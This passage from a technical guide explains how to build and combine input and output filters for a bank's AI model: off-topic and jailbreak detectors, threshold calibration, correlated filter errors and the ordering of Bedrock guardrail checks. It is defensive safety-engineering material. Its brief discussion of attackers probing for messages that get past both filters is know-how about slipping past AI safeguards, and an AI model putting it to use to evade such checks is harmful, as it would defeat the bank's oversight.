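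Next, the team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write system prompts for many kinds of application, along with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic user prompts for each. Language models tend to produce repetitive text, so the team varied the domain, length and style, and inserted random seed words. This produced more than two million pairs of system and user prompts. Nobody had to label them, because GPT-4o wrote each user prompt to be either on-topic or off-topic.

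Finally, they trained small models on a subset of the pairs. Each training example has a system prompt, a user prompt and a label of 1 for off-topic or 0 for on-topic. Because the system prompt is part of the input, the detector learns to judge whether a user prompt fits the system prompt instead of learning a list of forbidden subjects. A developer can therefore use it for a new application by supplying that application's system prompt, without retraining.

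The team built two versions. The bi-encoder embeds the system prompt and the user prompt separately before comparing them, which suits long system prompts. The cross-encoder reads both as one text and is usually more accurate when they are short. On 17,201 synthetic pairs that neither had seen in training, they compared with simpler methods as follows:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
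| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked whether the prompt is off-topic | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, told in its system prompt to refuse off-topic requests | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Similarity to six stored examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Similarity between system prompt and user prompt | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| The cross-encoder before training | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The trained models take about 30 milliseconds for each pair on a modest graphics processor. Their small lead over GPT-4o mini in precision grows when off-topic messages are rare. If half the test pairs were off-topic, as the team intended, a precision of 0.99 means the cross-encoder wrongly flagged about 1% of the valid prompts, and GPT-4o mini about 5%. If only 50 of 1,000 messages to a real chatbot were off-topic, both methods would catch nearly all 50. The cross-encoder would also block about 10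 of the 950 valid messages, and GPT-4o mini about 50, so about half of the messages GPT-4o mini blocked would be valid.

These figures come from prompts written by GPT-4o, and real users may write differently, which is the main weakness of synthetic data. Chua and colleagues partly checked this by testing on prompts from other language models. With prompts from Llama 3.1, recall dropped to 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder. That is still good, but Llama's prompts are also synthetic, and people make typing errors, change the subject midway and refer to things they said earlier. The team recommends sampling real messages after launch, labelling them and retraining. It tested mainly in English and on single messages, and it warns that "off-topic" loses its meaning when a system prompt allows almost any subject.

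The team also paired harmful prompts with random, specialised system prompts, and reports that the bi-encoder flagged between 86% and 99% of them, depending on the dataset. But these prompts were off-topic as well as harmful, so the result doesn't show that the detector would stop, say, a harmful question about tax sent to a tax assistant.

For the same reason, the bank can't use an off-topic detector to enforce its advice rule. "Should I move my savings into your global fund?" is on-topic for a bank. But the bank can reuse the method, since GovTech has applied it to undesired model outputs as well as to prompts. The bank would write out the FCA's four conditions, then have a language model produce pairs of answers that differ only in whether they recommend the fund to this customer. The pairs need to be this close because, if all the compliant examples were about opening hours, the classifier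 could score perfectly by detecting the word "fund".

### Sentinel: one score for each detector

GovTech offers these classifiers to government developers through a service called Sentinel. The application sends a text and names the detectors it wants, and Sentinel returns their scores. GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024) includes a sample request that runs a three-word test message through LionGuard, a jailbreak detector called PromptGuard and the off-topic detector. Shortened and with the long decimals rounded, the response is:

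```
"outputs": {
    "lionguard":   { "binary": 0, "hateful": 0, ... "violent": 0 },
    "promptguard": { "jailbreak": 0.980 },
    "off-topic-2": { "off-topic": 0.286 }
}
```

The response contains no instruction to block or allow the message. LionGuard found nothing harmful in the message, but PromptGuard gave it a very high jailbreak score. The off-topic score is below the range of 0.4 to 0.6 where most of GovTech's users set their threshold, according to Chua and colleagues. An application with a threshold of 0.5 on each detector would block the message solely because of its PromptGuard score.

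Separate scores let each application respond in its own way. The bank might refuse a message with a high jailbreak score, but answer one with a high off-topic score by listing what the assistant can do. It shouldn't average the scores, because the three detectors measure different things. In the sample, LionGuard's overall score and the other two average 0.42, which would let the message through.

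Unlike Foundry, which blocks by default, Sentinel only returns scores, so a developer who calls it but never writes a rule to act on them gets no protection.

When GovTech published the sample in December 2024, Sentinel was a closed trial for Singapore's public officers, and GovTech advised against connecting it to production systems. By July 2025, LionGuard 2 was running on AI Guardian, the government platform that includes Sentinel, according to Tan and colleagues. Developers elsewhere can't use the service, but they can download LionGuard and the off-topic models and run them on their own servers.

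### Other ways to get a custom category

The simplest alternative to training a classifier is to store a few example sentences and flag any text whose embedding is close to theirs. The developer can change the rule in a minute by editing the examples. In GovTech's test, which used three examples, this method missed more than a third of the off-topic prompts because so few examples can't represent everything a user might ask. It should do better on a narrow rule with predictable wording. It will probably do badly on a rule against investment advice, because "many people hold the global fund" and "people like you should hold the global fund" have similar embeddings, but only the second breaks the rule.

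Running a trained classifier on an embedding adds little time. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for harmful prompts much like LionGuard, with an embedding model small enough to run locally. The filter takes 37.6 milliseconds in total, nearly all of it for the embedding, compared with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a language model that does a similar job.

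A developer can also describe the topic in plain language and have a cloud platform detect it, as with AWS's denied topics and their 200-character definitions. This requires no training data. Chua and colleagues did not compare trained detectors with the cloud platforms' custom topics, so the bank would have to do that on its own examples.

The most flexible option is a language model that reads a written policy along with each text and judges whether the text complies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers can download, works this way. When the FCA's rules change, the bank edits a paragraph of the policy, and the new rule applies to the next message. However, the model may apply the policy incorrectly.

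*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list every rule that a conversation broke and no others. It used 1,000 conversations and policies that contained 16 to 33 rules on average. When the rules were independent of one another, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the whole list right in 38.6% of cases. When some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, it did so in 2.0%. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5, a much more expensive judge, scored 54.0% and 35.3% in the same two settings.

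gpt-oss-safeguard's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the researchers asked it about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant parts of the policy. The model apparently understood many of the rules but couldn't apply them reliably when given the full document. Checking rules separately costs more because each rule needs its own call. The bank has only one rule to check, and giving a yes-or-no verdict on one rule is much easier than producing an exact list, so these percentages understate how often such a model would judge the bank's answers correctly.

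The errors are still relevant to the bank. Zhang and colleagues found that models often react to a suspicious phrase without checking who said it or whether the sentence denies it. "I can't tell you whether the global fund is right for you" contains most of the words of a recommendation, and a judge that made this error would block it. Models also applied exceptions too readily when one phrase seemed to fit. A judge that did this could pass an answer that opens with "in general terms" and ends by telling the customer to buy.

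Delay used to be the other objection. *LPG* (2026), a paper on faster policy-reading filters, reports that models which reason in writing before they answer are three to four times slower than those that don't. Several developments in 2026 reduce this delay. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that first finds the relevant part of an editable set of policies and then judges the text against it. It classified 93.72% of 7,033 test cases correctly. A single judgement took 58 milliseconds on average, or 240 milliseconds including the search for the right policy.

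Companies now also sell "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft followed in October with Microsoft-Decision-1, which it offers in Foundry. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* gives TypeSafe's own figures for Jev, which are response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. If the bank sent 700 tokens of policy and answer per check, a million checks would cost about $29.

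There is little independent evidence on these models, and it suggests that how a developer phrases the question matters a great deal. Tech Trenches describes one engineer's test of Jev as a gate for computer commands. Splitting a vague judgement into separate questions and combining the answers in code cut wrongful blocks from 14.5% to 1.8%, though on a hand-built set of only 130 commands. In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, the security company Abnormal ran 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails and measured how many attacks each would catch if 99% of its flags had to be correct. Most of the models, including every open one that Abnormal hosted itself, caught only a small fraction. Among the cheap options, only OpenAI's Decisions API did better. A model that looks accurate on average can be nearly useless to a developer who tolerates very few wrongful blocks.

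| Method | Measured accuracy | Delay | Data needed | To change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to examples | Precision 0.94, recall 0.63 (Chua and colleagues) | About one embedding call | A handful of sentences | Edit the sentences |
| Small trained classifier | Precision 0.99, recall 0.95 to 0.99 (Chua and colleagues) | About 30 ms | Thousands of labelled or synthetic texts | Relabel, retrain and retest |
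| Topic described on a cloud platform | Not in GovTech's comparison | Depends on the platform | A short definition and a few phrases | Edit the definition |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, one rule at a time | Exact list of broken rules in 42% to 47% of cases with familiar terms (Zhang and colleagues) | Longer if the model reasons in writing | A written policy | Edit the policy |
| Fast policy-reading model | 93.72% of verdicts correct (*Jev-Guard*) | 58 ms, or 240 ms with the policy search | A written policy | Edit the policy |

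The accuracy figures come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the methods. Only the first two rows share a test set, which consists of synthetic prompts.

These methods also work in sequence. For LionGuard, large language models labelled texts according to a written definition, and a small classifier then learned to reproduce those labels at a fraction of the cost. The bank could start with a policy-reading model while its lawyers are still revising the definition. Once the definition is stable, that model's labels, corrected by compliance staff, could train a small classifier. When the rule changes, the bank would edit the labelling prompt and run it again. Every method needs some labelled examples so that the bank can check whether its filter works.

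### Calibration and the choice of a threshold

To check whether a classifier is calibrated, a developer groups labelled texts by score and counts the violations in each group. Chua and colleagues did this for their cross-encoder. Its scores closely matched the actual share of off-topic prompts, especially at high scores, but they ran the check on synthetic pairs.

That match no longer holds if violations become more or less common. If half the training data was off-topic but only one live message in 20 is, the detector's scores will be too high because they reflect the training rate. The developer can correct them using odds (the probability of a violation divided by the probability of none). A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of an off-topic message were 1 to 1 in training and are 1 to 19 in live traffic, so the developer divides 9 by 19 and gets odds of about 0.47, which is a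 probability of 32%. This assumes that off-topic messages have become rarer but otherwise look the same as before.

Calibrated scores allow a developer to derive the threshold from the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an answer breaks the rule, *M* the cost of a miss and *W* the cost of a wrongful block. Letting the answer through costs *p* × *M* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *W*. Blocking is cheaper when

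*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If the bank considers an improper recommendation nine times as bad as a wrongly withheld explanation, it should block anything with more than a 10% probability of being an improper recommendation.

With uncalibrated scores the formula gives the wrong threshold, and the bank has to find a good one by counting. Suppose it runs its advice classifier in shadow mode, and staff label 5,000 of the assistant's answers, of which 50 turn out to be personal recommendations. These invented results count a miss as 9 and a wrongful block as 1:

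| Threshold | Recommendations caught | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48 | 2 | 60 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 6 | 19 | 73 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 140 |

The best of the three thresholds is 0.5, well above the 0.1 that the formula suggests, because the classifier's scores run high. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks 45 more answers, but only 4 of them (9%) are recommendations. If the scores were accurate probabilities, 30% to 50% of those answers would be recommendations. Blocking them is not quite worthwhile, because 9% is just below the formula's 10%.

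The bank shouldn't make much of the difference between 78 and 73, because catching 44 of just 50 recommendations is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 76% to 94%. The bank should also choose the threshold on one part of the labelled answers and measure the errors on another, since a threshold will look better on the answers used to choose it than on new ones.

Finding the 50 recommendations takes most of the labelling time when only one answer in 100 contains one. A reasonable way to save time is to label all the high-scoring answers and a random sample of the low-scoring ones. Without the sample, staff would never see the recommendations that the classifier missed. If the sample covers one low-scoring answer in 20, the bank counts each miss in it as 20 when estimating its totals.

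Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, has noticed people accepting the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Ahmed and colleagues used their validation data to choose 0.25 for Reflex-Guard, and one group of harmful prompts needed a threshold as low as 0.03. Abnormal instead sets the precision it requires, because every wrongful block removes a legitimate email from someone's inbox, and accepts the recall that results. The bank could do the same by deciding how many proper explanations it is willing to withhold in a day.

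## A bank assistant in numbers: how the errors of two filters combine

The bank's customers experience the combined errors of its two filters. These depend on how much the filters' mistakes overlap and on what the application does when only one filter fires. All figures in the example below are invented, since real filters' error rates vary a great deal from test to test.

The assistant receives 100,000 messages a day. Of these, 99,000 are legitimate, 800 ask for investment advice that the bank is not allowed to give, and 200 are jailbreak attempts. For now, we assume the bank treats requests for such advice as violations and tries to stop them before the model reads them.

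| Invented daily traffic | Messages | Vendor filter blocks | Custom classifier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate messages | 99,000 | 990 (1%) | 1,980 (2%) |
| Requests for forbidden advice | 800 | 0 | 720 (90%) |
| Jailbreak attempts | 200 | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) |

### When either filter can block

If either filter can block a message on its own, a jailbreak passes only when both miss it. The vendor filter misses 20% of jailbreaks and the custom classifier misses 30%. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one filter doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both filters miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of jailbreaks. That is 12 jailbreaks a day, compared with 40 for the vendor filter alone. The 80 advice requests that the custom classifier misses still pass.

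A legitimate message passes only if neither filter blocks it, which happens in 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.02% of cases. The two filters therefore wrongly block 2.98% of legitimate messages, or about 2,950 a day. This is almost the sum of their separate rates, because both filters block the same legitimate message only about 20 times a day. If the filters tended to block the same legitimate messages, the total would be lower, but never below the 1,980 that the custom classifier blocks.

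This arithmetic assumes that both filters read the same text and that neither changes it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards altered the prompt or the model's instructions, which changed what the others judged.

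### Misses that coincide

The figure of 12 jailbreaks depends on independence. Let *m₁* and *m₂* be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and positive when they tend to coincide. A correlation is the amount by which the joint rate exceeds *m₁m₂*, divided by the standard deviations of the two events. The standard deviation of an event that happens with probability *m* is √(*m*(1 − *m*)). Rearranging gives

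joint miss = *m₁m₂* + ρ√(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*)*m₂*(1 − *m₂*))

For the bank's filters, the square root is about 0.183.

| Correlation of misses | Both filters miss | Jailbreaks that pass each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 12 |
| 0.25 | 11% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 30 |
| 0.76 (full overlap) | 20% | 40 |

At full overlap, the custom classifier misses every jailbreak that the vendor filter misses, plus some others, so the pair catches no more jailbreaks than the vendor filter alone. The correlation can't exceed 0.76 because filters with different miss rates can't miss exactly the same messages. Using a correlation of 1 in the formula would give a joint miss rate of 24%, which is impossible when the vendor filter misses only 20%.

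Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a positive correlation between the two filters' misses shrinks the benefit of the second filter without removing it. Of the 40 jailbreaks that the vendor filter misses, the custom classifier catches 28 if the misses are independent and about 10 if the correlation is 0.5.

### Evidence that separate systems fail together

Software engineers faced this question when some hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data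 whether to launch a missile interceptor.

The programs were very reliable individually. In a million tests, six of them never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. That happened on 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two tests eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one of them checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that certain parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They cautioned that they had studied only one application, and that their result didn't make multiple versions useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating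 the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Filters learn from examples instead of being programmed line by line, so the experiment is only an analogy for the bank. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides closer evidence from filters that judge the actions an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. Yang also paired one of these judges with a layer of 174 text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% alone. Both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

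The correlations between Yang's judges ranged from about 0.15 to 0.60. At those values, 17 to 34 jailbreaks a day would pass the bank's filters instead of 12. The bank's two jailbreak checks are both semantic classifiers, so they are probably more like Yang's pairs of judges than like the mixed pair.

Buying the filters from different companies may not help much. Yang found no clear advantage in using judges from different vendors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even across providers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, and all nine judges were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items, far more often than independence predicts.

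Other measures of shared error are harder to apply to filters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third by chance. But two yes-or-no filters that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer, so we can't use this percentage as ρ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three vendors' models. Those correlations may be high partly because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once.

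Yang's results favour combining different kinds of filter, but only if each suits the traffic. The rule layer had a miss rate of 52.9% on actions involving cloud systems, which its rules hadn't been written for. On another team's test set, where every filter missed most cases, the errors of the rules and a judge were only about midway between fully overlapping and independent. Yang's tests also didn't include an adaptive attacker, who could watch which messages get through and look for ones that both filters miss. The filters' errors may be more correlated on such an attacker's messages than on a fixed test set.

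The bank can measure the overlap by sending the same 200 known jailbreaks through both filters and counting how many both miss. About 12 shared misses would suggest that the filters' errors are independent, and about 30 would suggest a correlation of 0.5. A test with 20 jailbreaks would be too small, because the expected counts would be about one and three, which are too close to tell apart reliably.

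The bank should repeat this count before paying for an upgrade. Yang added extra rules that cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth. The extra rules caught nothing new when combined with any three of the four judges, because the judges had already caught those cases.

### Why most blocks are wrong

If the two filters' misses are independent, together they block 188 jailbreaks and 720 advice requests a day. They also block 2,950 legitimate messages, so only 908 of 3,858 blocks, or 24%, are correct. The pair looks much better when judged by the 91% of violations it stops and the 97% of legitimate messages it passes.

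Legitimate messages outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so 3% of the legitimate messages is a much larger number than 91% of the violations. If π is the share of traffic that violates a rule (the base rate), *c* the share of violations caught and *w* the rate of wrongful blocks, then

share of blocks that are right = π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*w*)

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins. The journal version (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test would correctly identify 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are healthy, so only about 1% of those who test positive would have the disease.

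If both filters caught every violation, the bank's 24% would rise to only 25%. Halving each filter's rate of wrongful blocks would raise it to 38%.

Adding a filter can lower the share of blocks that are correct. When the custom classifier runs alone, 30% of its blocks are correct, a higher share than for the pair. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar drop among detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, but only 13% of an ensemble's, because the ensemble had 9.4 times the detector's false-positive rate.

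A filter can be worth adding even if only a small share of its blocks are correct. Adding the vendor filter to the custom classifier stops 48 more jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 970 more legitimate messages. On these figures, adding it is worthwhile only if a missed jailbreak does more harm than about 20 wrongful blocks. With a correlation of 0.5, the vendor filter stops only 30 more jailbreaks, and the threshold rises to about 33 wrongful blocks. The example leaves out violence and self-harm, which give the bank other reasons to keep the vendor filter.

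A filter's false alerts also depend on the mix of legitimate messages it receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that several detectors flagged harmless cases more often when they resembled attacks. One detector was good at ranking attacks above harmless cases (0.879, where 1 is perfect), but it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of cases were attacks.

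The custom classifier's 2% rate of wrongful blocks could hide a similar difference. Suppose 10,000 of the legitimate messages are about investments and the classifier wrongly blocks 15% of them, or 1,500. It then blocks 480 of the other 89,000, about 0.5%. Customers asking what a bond is would be blocked far more often than those asking for a balance. If a fall in share prices doubled the number of investment questions while total traffic stayed the same, wrongful blocks would rise from 1,980 to about 3,430 without any change to the classifier.

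One remedy is to check only where violations are relatively common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting some checks to high-value decisions for this reason. In its hypothetical example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the interactions it interrupts are attacks. If attacks become ten times rarer, keeping that share about the same requires cutting wrongful interruptions to 0.1% of harmless interactions.

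### Requiring both filters to agree

The bank could instead block a message only when both filters flag it. If their errors are independent, this catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of jailbreaks, or 112 a day, and wrongly blocks 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of legitimate messages, or about 20 a day. About 85% of blocked messages are then jailbreaks, but 88 jailbreaks a day get through.

The rule lets all 800 advice requests through because the vendor filter never flags them, even though the custom classifier correctly flags 720. Requiring agreement makes sense only for violations that both filters are designed to detect.

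The low number of wrongful blocks also depends on the two filters making errors independently. Some harmless messages look suspicious to any filter, such as a scam email that a customer pastes in to ask whether it is real. If the correlation between the filters' wrongful blocks is 0.5, the formula used for misses shows that both filters fire on 0.72% of legitimate messages, and the daily total of wrongful blocks rises from 20 to about 710.

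The bank can use a different rule for each category. Suppose that the custom classifier's 2% of wrongful blocks consists of 1.5% from its advice category and 0.5% from its jailbreak category, while all of the vendor filter's 1% comes from its jailbreak detector. A mixed rule could then be:

```
if custom.advice:
    block
elif vendor.jailbreak and custom.jailbreak:
    block
elif vendor.jailbreak or custom.jailbreak:
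    answer without access to tools or account data
else:
    answer normally
```

This rule blocks 720 advice requests, 112 jailbreaks and about 1,490 legitimate messages. Another 76 jailbreaks and about 1,460 legitimate messages go to the restricted assistant, which can explain what a bond is but can't look up a balance.

| Rule, with independent errors | Jailbreaks blocked (of 200) | Advice requests blocked (of 800) | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
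|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor filter alone | 160 | 0 | 990 | 14% |
| Custom classifier alone | 140 | 720 | 1,980 | 30% |
| Block if either fires | 188 | 720 | 2,950 | 24% |
| Block if both fire | 112 | 0 | 20 | 85% |
| Mixed rule | 112 | 720 | 1,490 | 36% |

The mixed rule works only if the vendor's jailbreak detector can return its result without blocking the prompt. Foundry's annotations allow this for models but apparently not for agents. If the detector blocks prompts itself, the bank is back to blocking whenever either filter fires.

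### Dividing a budget for wrongful blocks

The bank might let its filters wrongly block at most 1% of legitimate messages, or 990 a day. At the current settings, blocking a message when either filter flags it would wrongly block almost three times that many, and the vendor filter alone would reach the limit. Since the combined rate of wrongful blocks is nearly the sum of the two filters' rates, the bank can divide the 1% between the filters and raise their thresholds until each stays within its share.

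To choose the shares, the bank needs each filter's miss rate at each setting. Suppose the vendor filter misses 40% of jailbreaks when allowed a false-positive rate of 0.25%, and the custom classifier misses 45% of jailbreaks and 22% of advice requests when allowed 0.75%. If the two filters' misses are independent, 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% of jailbreaks get past both. That means 36 jailbreaks get through, along with 176 advice requests. The other rows below use similar invented rates.

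| Vendor filter's share | Custom classifier's share | Jailbreaks missed | Advice requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 (off) | 40 | 800 |
| 0.75% | 0.25% | 34 | 360 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 33 | 240 |
| 0.25% | 0.75% | 36 | 176 |
| 0 (off) | 1% | 80 | 144 |

An equal split is probably the wrong choice. Moving a quarter of a percentage point from the vendor filter to the custom classifier stops 64 more advice requests but lets 3 more jailbreaks through, so the equal split is better only if a missed jailbreak is more than about 21 times as bad as a missed advice request. Switching the vendor filter off goes too far, because it stops another 32 advice requests but lets 44 more jailbreaks through.

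In practice, the bank may have less choice, because Foundry's yes-or-no jailbreak detector has no adjustable threshold. If it wrongly blocked 0.6% of legitimate messages, the custom classifier could wrongly block only another 0.4% within the 1% total, unless the bank set Foundry's detector to report messages without blocking them.

The bank can also use the budget to decide which test results to ask for. Since benign prompts far outnumber jailbreaks, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures how many attacks detectors catch at false-positive rates as low as 0.1%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting this separately for each family of attack, then checking the rate of wrongful blocks on harmless traffic similar to the deployed system's. A threshold that meets a 1% budget on a vendor's test set may exceed it on prompts from the bank's customers.

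### Checking the answer instead of the question

So far, the bank has counted every request for forbidden advice as a violation, although only the answer can break the rule. An output check could therefore replace or supplement the input check for advice.

Suppose that, with no advice checks, one answer in 100 would contain an improper recommendation, or 1,000 a day. Of these, 240 would be replies to the 800 advice requests and 760 to legitimate questions. The error rates for the output check come from the invented results of the bank's shadow-mode test. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 88% of improper recommendations and wrongly blocked about 0.38% of proper answers.

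| Where the bank checks for advice | Improper recommendations that reach customers | Legitimate messages or proper answers wrongly blocked | Advice requests stopped before the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 773 | 1,485 | 720 |
| Output only | 120 | 380 | 0 |
| Both | 93 | 1,860 | 720 |

The input check does badly because it can't detect the 760 improper recommendations that follow legitimate questions. It stops only the few whose questions it wrongly blocks. It also turns away 720 people who asked for advice, about 500 of whom would have received a proper general answer. Adding it to the output check prevents 27 more improper recommendations a day but causes almost 1,500 more wrongful blocks. On these figures, the bank should check for advice only in the output.

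Jailbreaks are different, because the bank has reason to stop them before the model can read them and use a tool. An output check can still catch some of those that pass. About 2 jailbreaks succeed each day if 12 get past both input filters, the model refuses half of those, and the output check stops 60% of the harmful answers. If the input filters' misses have a correlation of 0.5, 30 get past and 6 succeed. Both results assume that the model and the output check do as well on these jailbreaks as on any others. They may do worse, since jailbreaks that get past two filters are likely to be among the harder ones.

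## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: the order of checks, their delay and their upkeep

Two filters that leave the text unchanged block the same messages in either order, but the order affects how long customers wait, what the bank pays and which companies receive the messages. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to language models, is useful for comparing the two orders because developers can run its filter, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, either inside a model call or separately.

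### The sequence inside a model call

A Bedrock guardrail is a set of policies, which can include the harm categories, denied topics, word lists and filters for personal data. If the bank attaches a guardrail to a model call, Bedrock checks the customer's message against every policy in parallel, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. If a policy blocks the message, Bedrock returns a notice the bank wrote in advance. Otherwise the model answers and Bedrock checks the answer. It then delivers the answer unchanged, replaces it with a notice or masks personal details in it.

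When a message is blocked, AWS charges the bank for checking it but not for running the model. When an answer is blocked, AWS charges for checking the message, running the model and checking the answer, just as it does when an answer reaches the customer. Microsoft also charges for evaluating a blocked prompt, according to its *Content streaming*, and for a blocked answer it charges for the prompt and whatever the model wrote before the block.

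Denied topics let the bank add its own rule to this sequence without another call. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes separate actions for questions and answers, so the bank could block personal recommendations in answers and only record the topic when it comes up in questions.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Guardrails doesn't check that reasoning, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, so the bank shouldn't show it to customers unless its own classifier has checked it.

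### Calling the filter separately

AWS also offers ApplyGuardrail, an interface that checks text against a guardrail without calling a model. The developer labels the text as input or output, and Bedrock returns a verdict. The bank can make this call before its custom classifier, after it or at the same time. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) suggests checking a question before the application searches documents for an answer. The bank could also keep its denied topic in one guardrail and the harm categories in another, and apply them at different points.

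AWS's sample request shows why the bank might want to separate them. In it, the guardrail blocks a question about how to invest for retirement because the question falls under a denied topic named "Fiduciary Advice". The bank would apply that topic only to answers.

In June 2026, AWS introduced a second standalone interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). Like Sentinel, it returns scores and never blocks anything itself. Developers can call it before or after the model, and before or after a tool runs (AWS, *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*), so it can check the tool calls and tool responses that guardrails on model calls leave out.

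The new interface has no denied topics, so the bank's advice rule has to stay in ApplyGuardrail or in the bank's own classifier. The interface has separate checks for jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract the system prompt, according to AWS's *Concepts*. The bank could run the jailbreak check on what a customer types and the injection check on what she uploads. AWS measures usage separately for each check, as its *Using the API* shows, so leaving out an irrelevant one should save money.

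The order of checks can change the verdicts if a filter rewrites the text. AWS's personal data filter can replace "Zaid" with "{NAME}" and mask ages and addresses. Suppose the model writes, "At 62, you would be better off in the bond fund." If Bedrock masks the age before the bank's classifier reads the answer, the classifier loses evidence that the advice is based on this customer's circumstances. The bank should run its advice check on the original answer and mask personal data afterwards, by moving the masking from the model call to a separate ApplyGuardrail call.

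### Three orders compared

A vendor filter built into a model call starts only when the application calls the model. If the bank wants its custom classifier to finish before that call, it can run the vendor filter first only by calling the filter separately.

Suppose the custom classifier takes 60 milliseconds, a separate vendor check takes 100, and the model's first word arrives 600 milliseconds after the model call begins, including the time taken by any filter inside the call. These timings are invented. The traffic is still 100,000 messages a day, of which the custom classifier blocks 2,840.

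| Order | Wait for the first word | Messages the vendor receives | Model calls wasted on messages the custom classifier blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom classifier first, then the model call with the vendor filter inside it | 660 ms | 97,160 | 0 |
| Separate vendor check first, then the custom classifier, then the model | 760 ms | 100,000 | 0 |
| Separate vendor check and custom classifier together, then the model | 700 ms | 100,000 | 0 |
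| Custom classifier and model call together | 600 ms | 100,000 | 2,840 |

Running the custom classifier first delays every request by 60 milliseconds, a tenth of the original wait. Starting it together with the model call avoids the delay, but the bank then makes 2,840 model calls a day for answers it will discard, which wastes about £14 a day if a call costs half a penny. If the bank checks for advice only in answers, the better option in the earlier arithmetic, its input classifier looks only for jailbreaks and blocks about 635 messages a day, which reduces the waste to about £3. For this bank, cost isn't a strong reason to choose either order.

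The order of the two filters matters even less to what the checks themselves cost. Let *a* and *b* be the costs of two checks, and *p* and *q* the shares of traffic they block. Running the check that costs *a* first costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* per message, and the opposite order costs *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. The first of these is lower when

*a*/*p* < *b*/*q*

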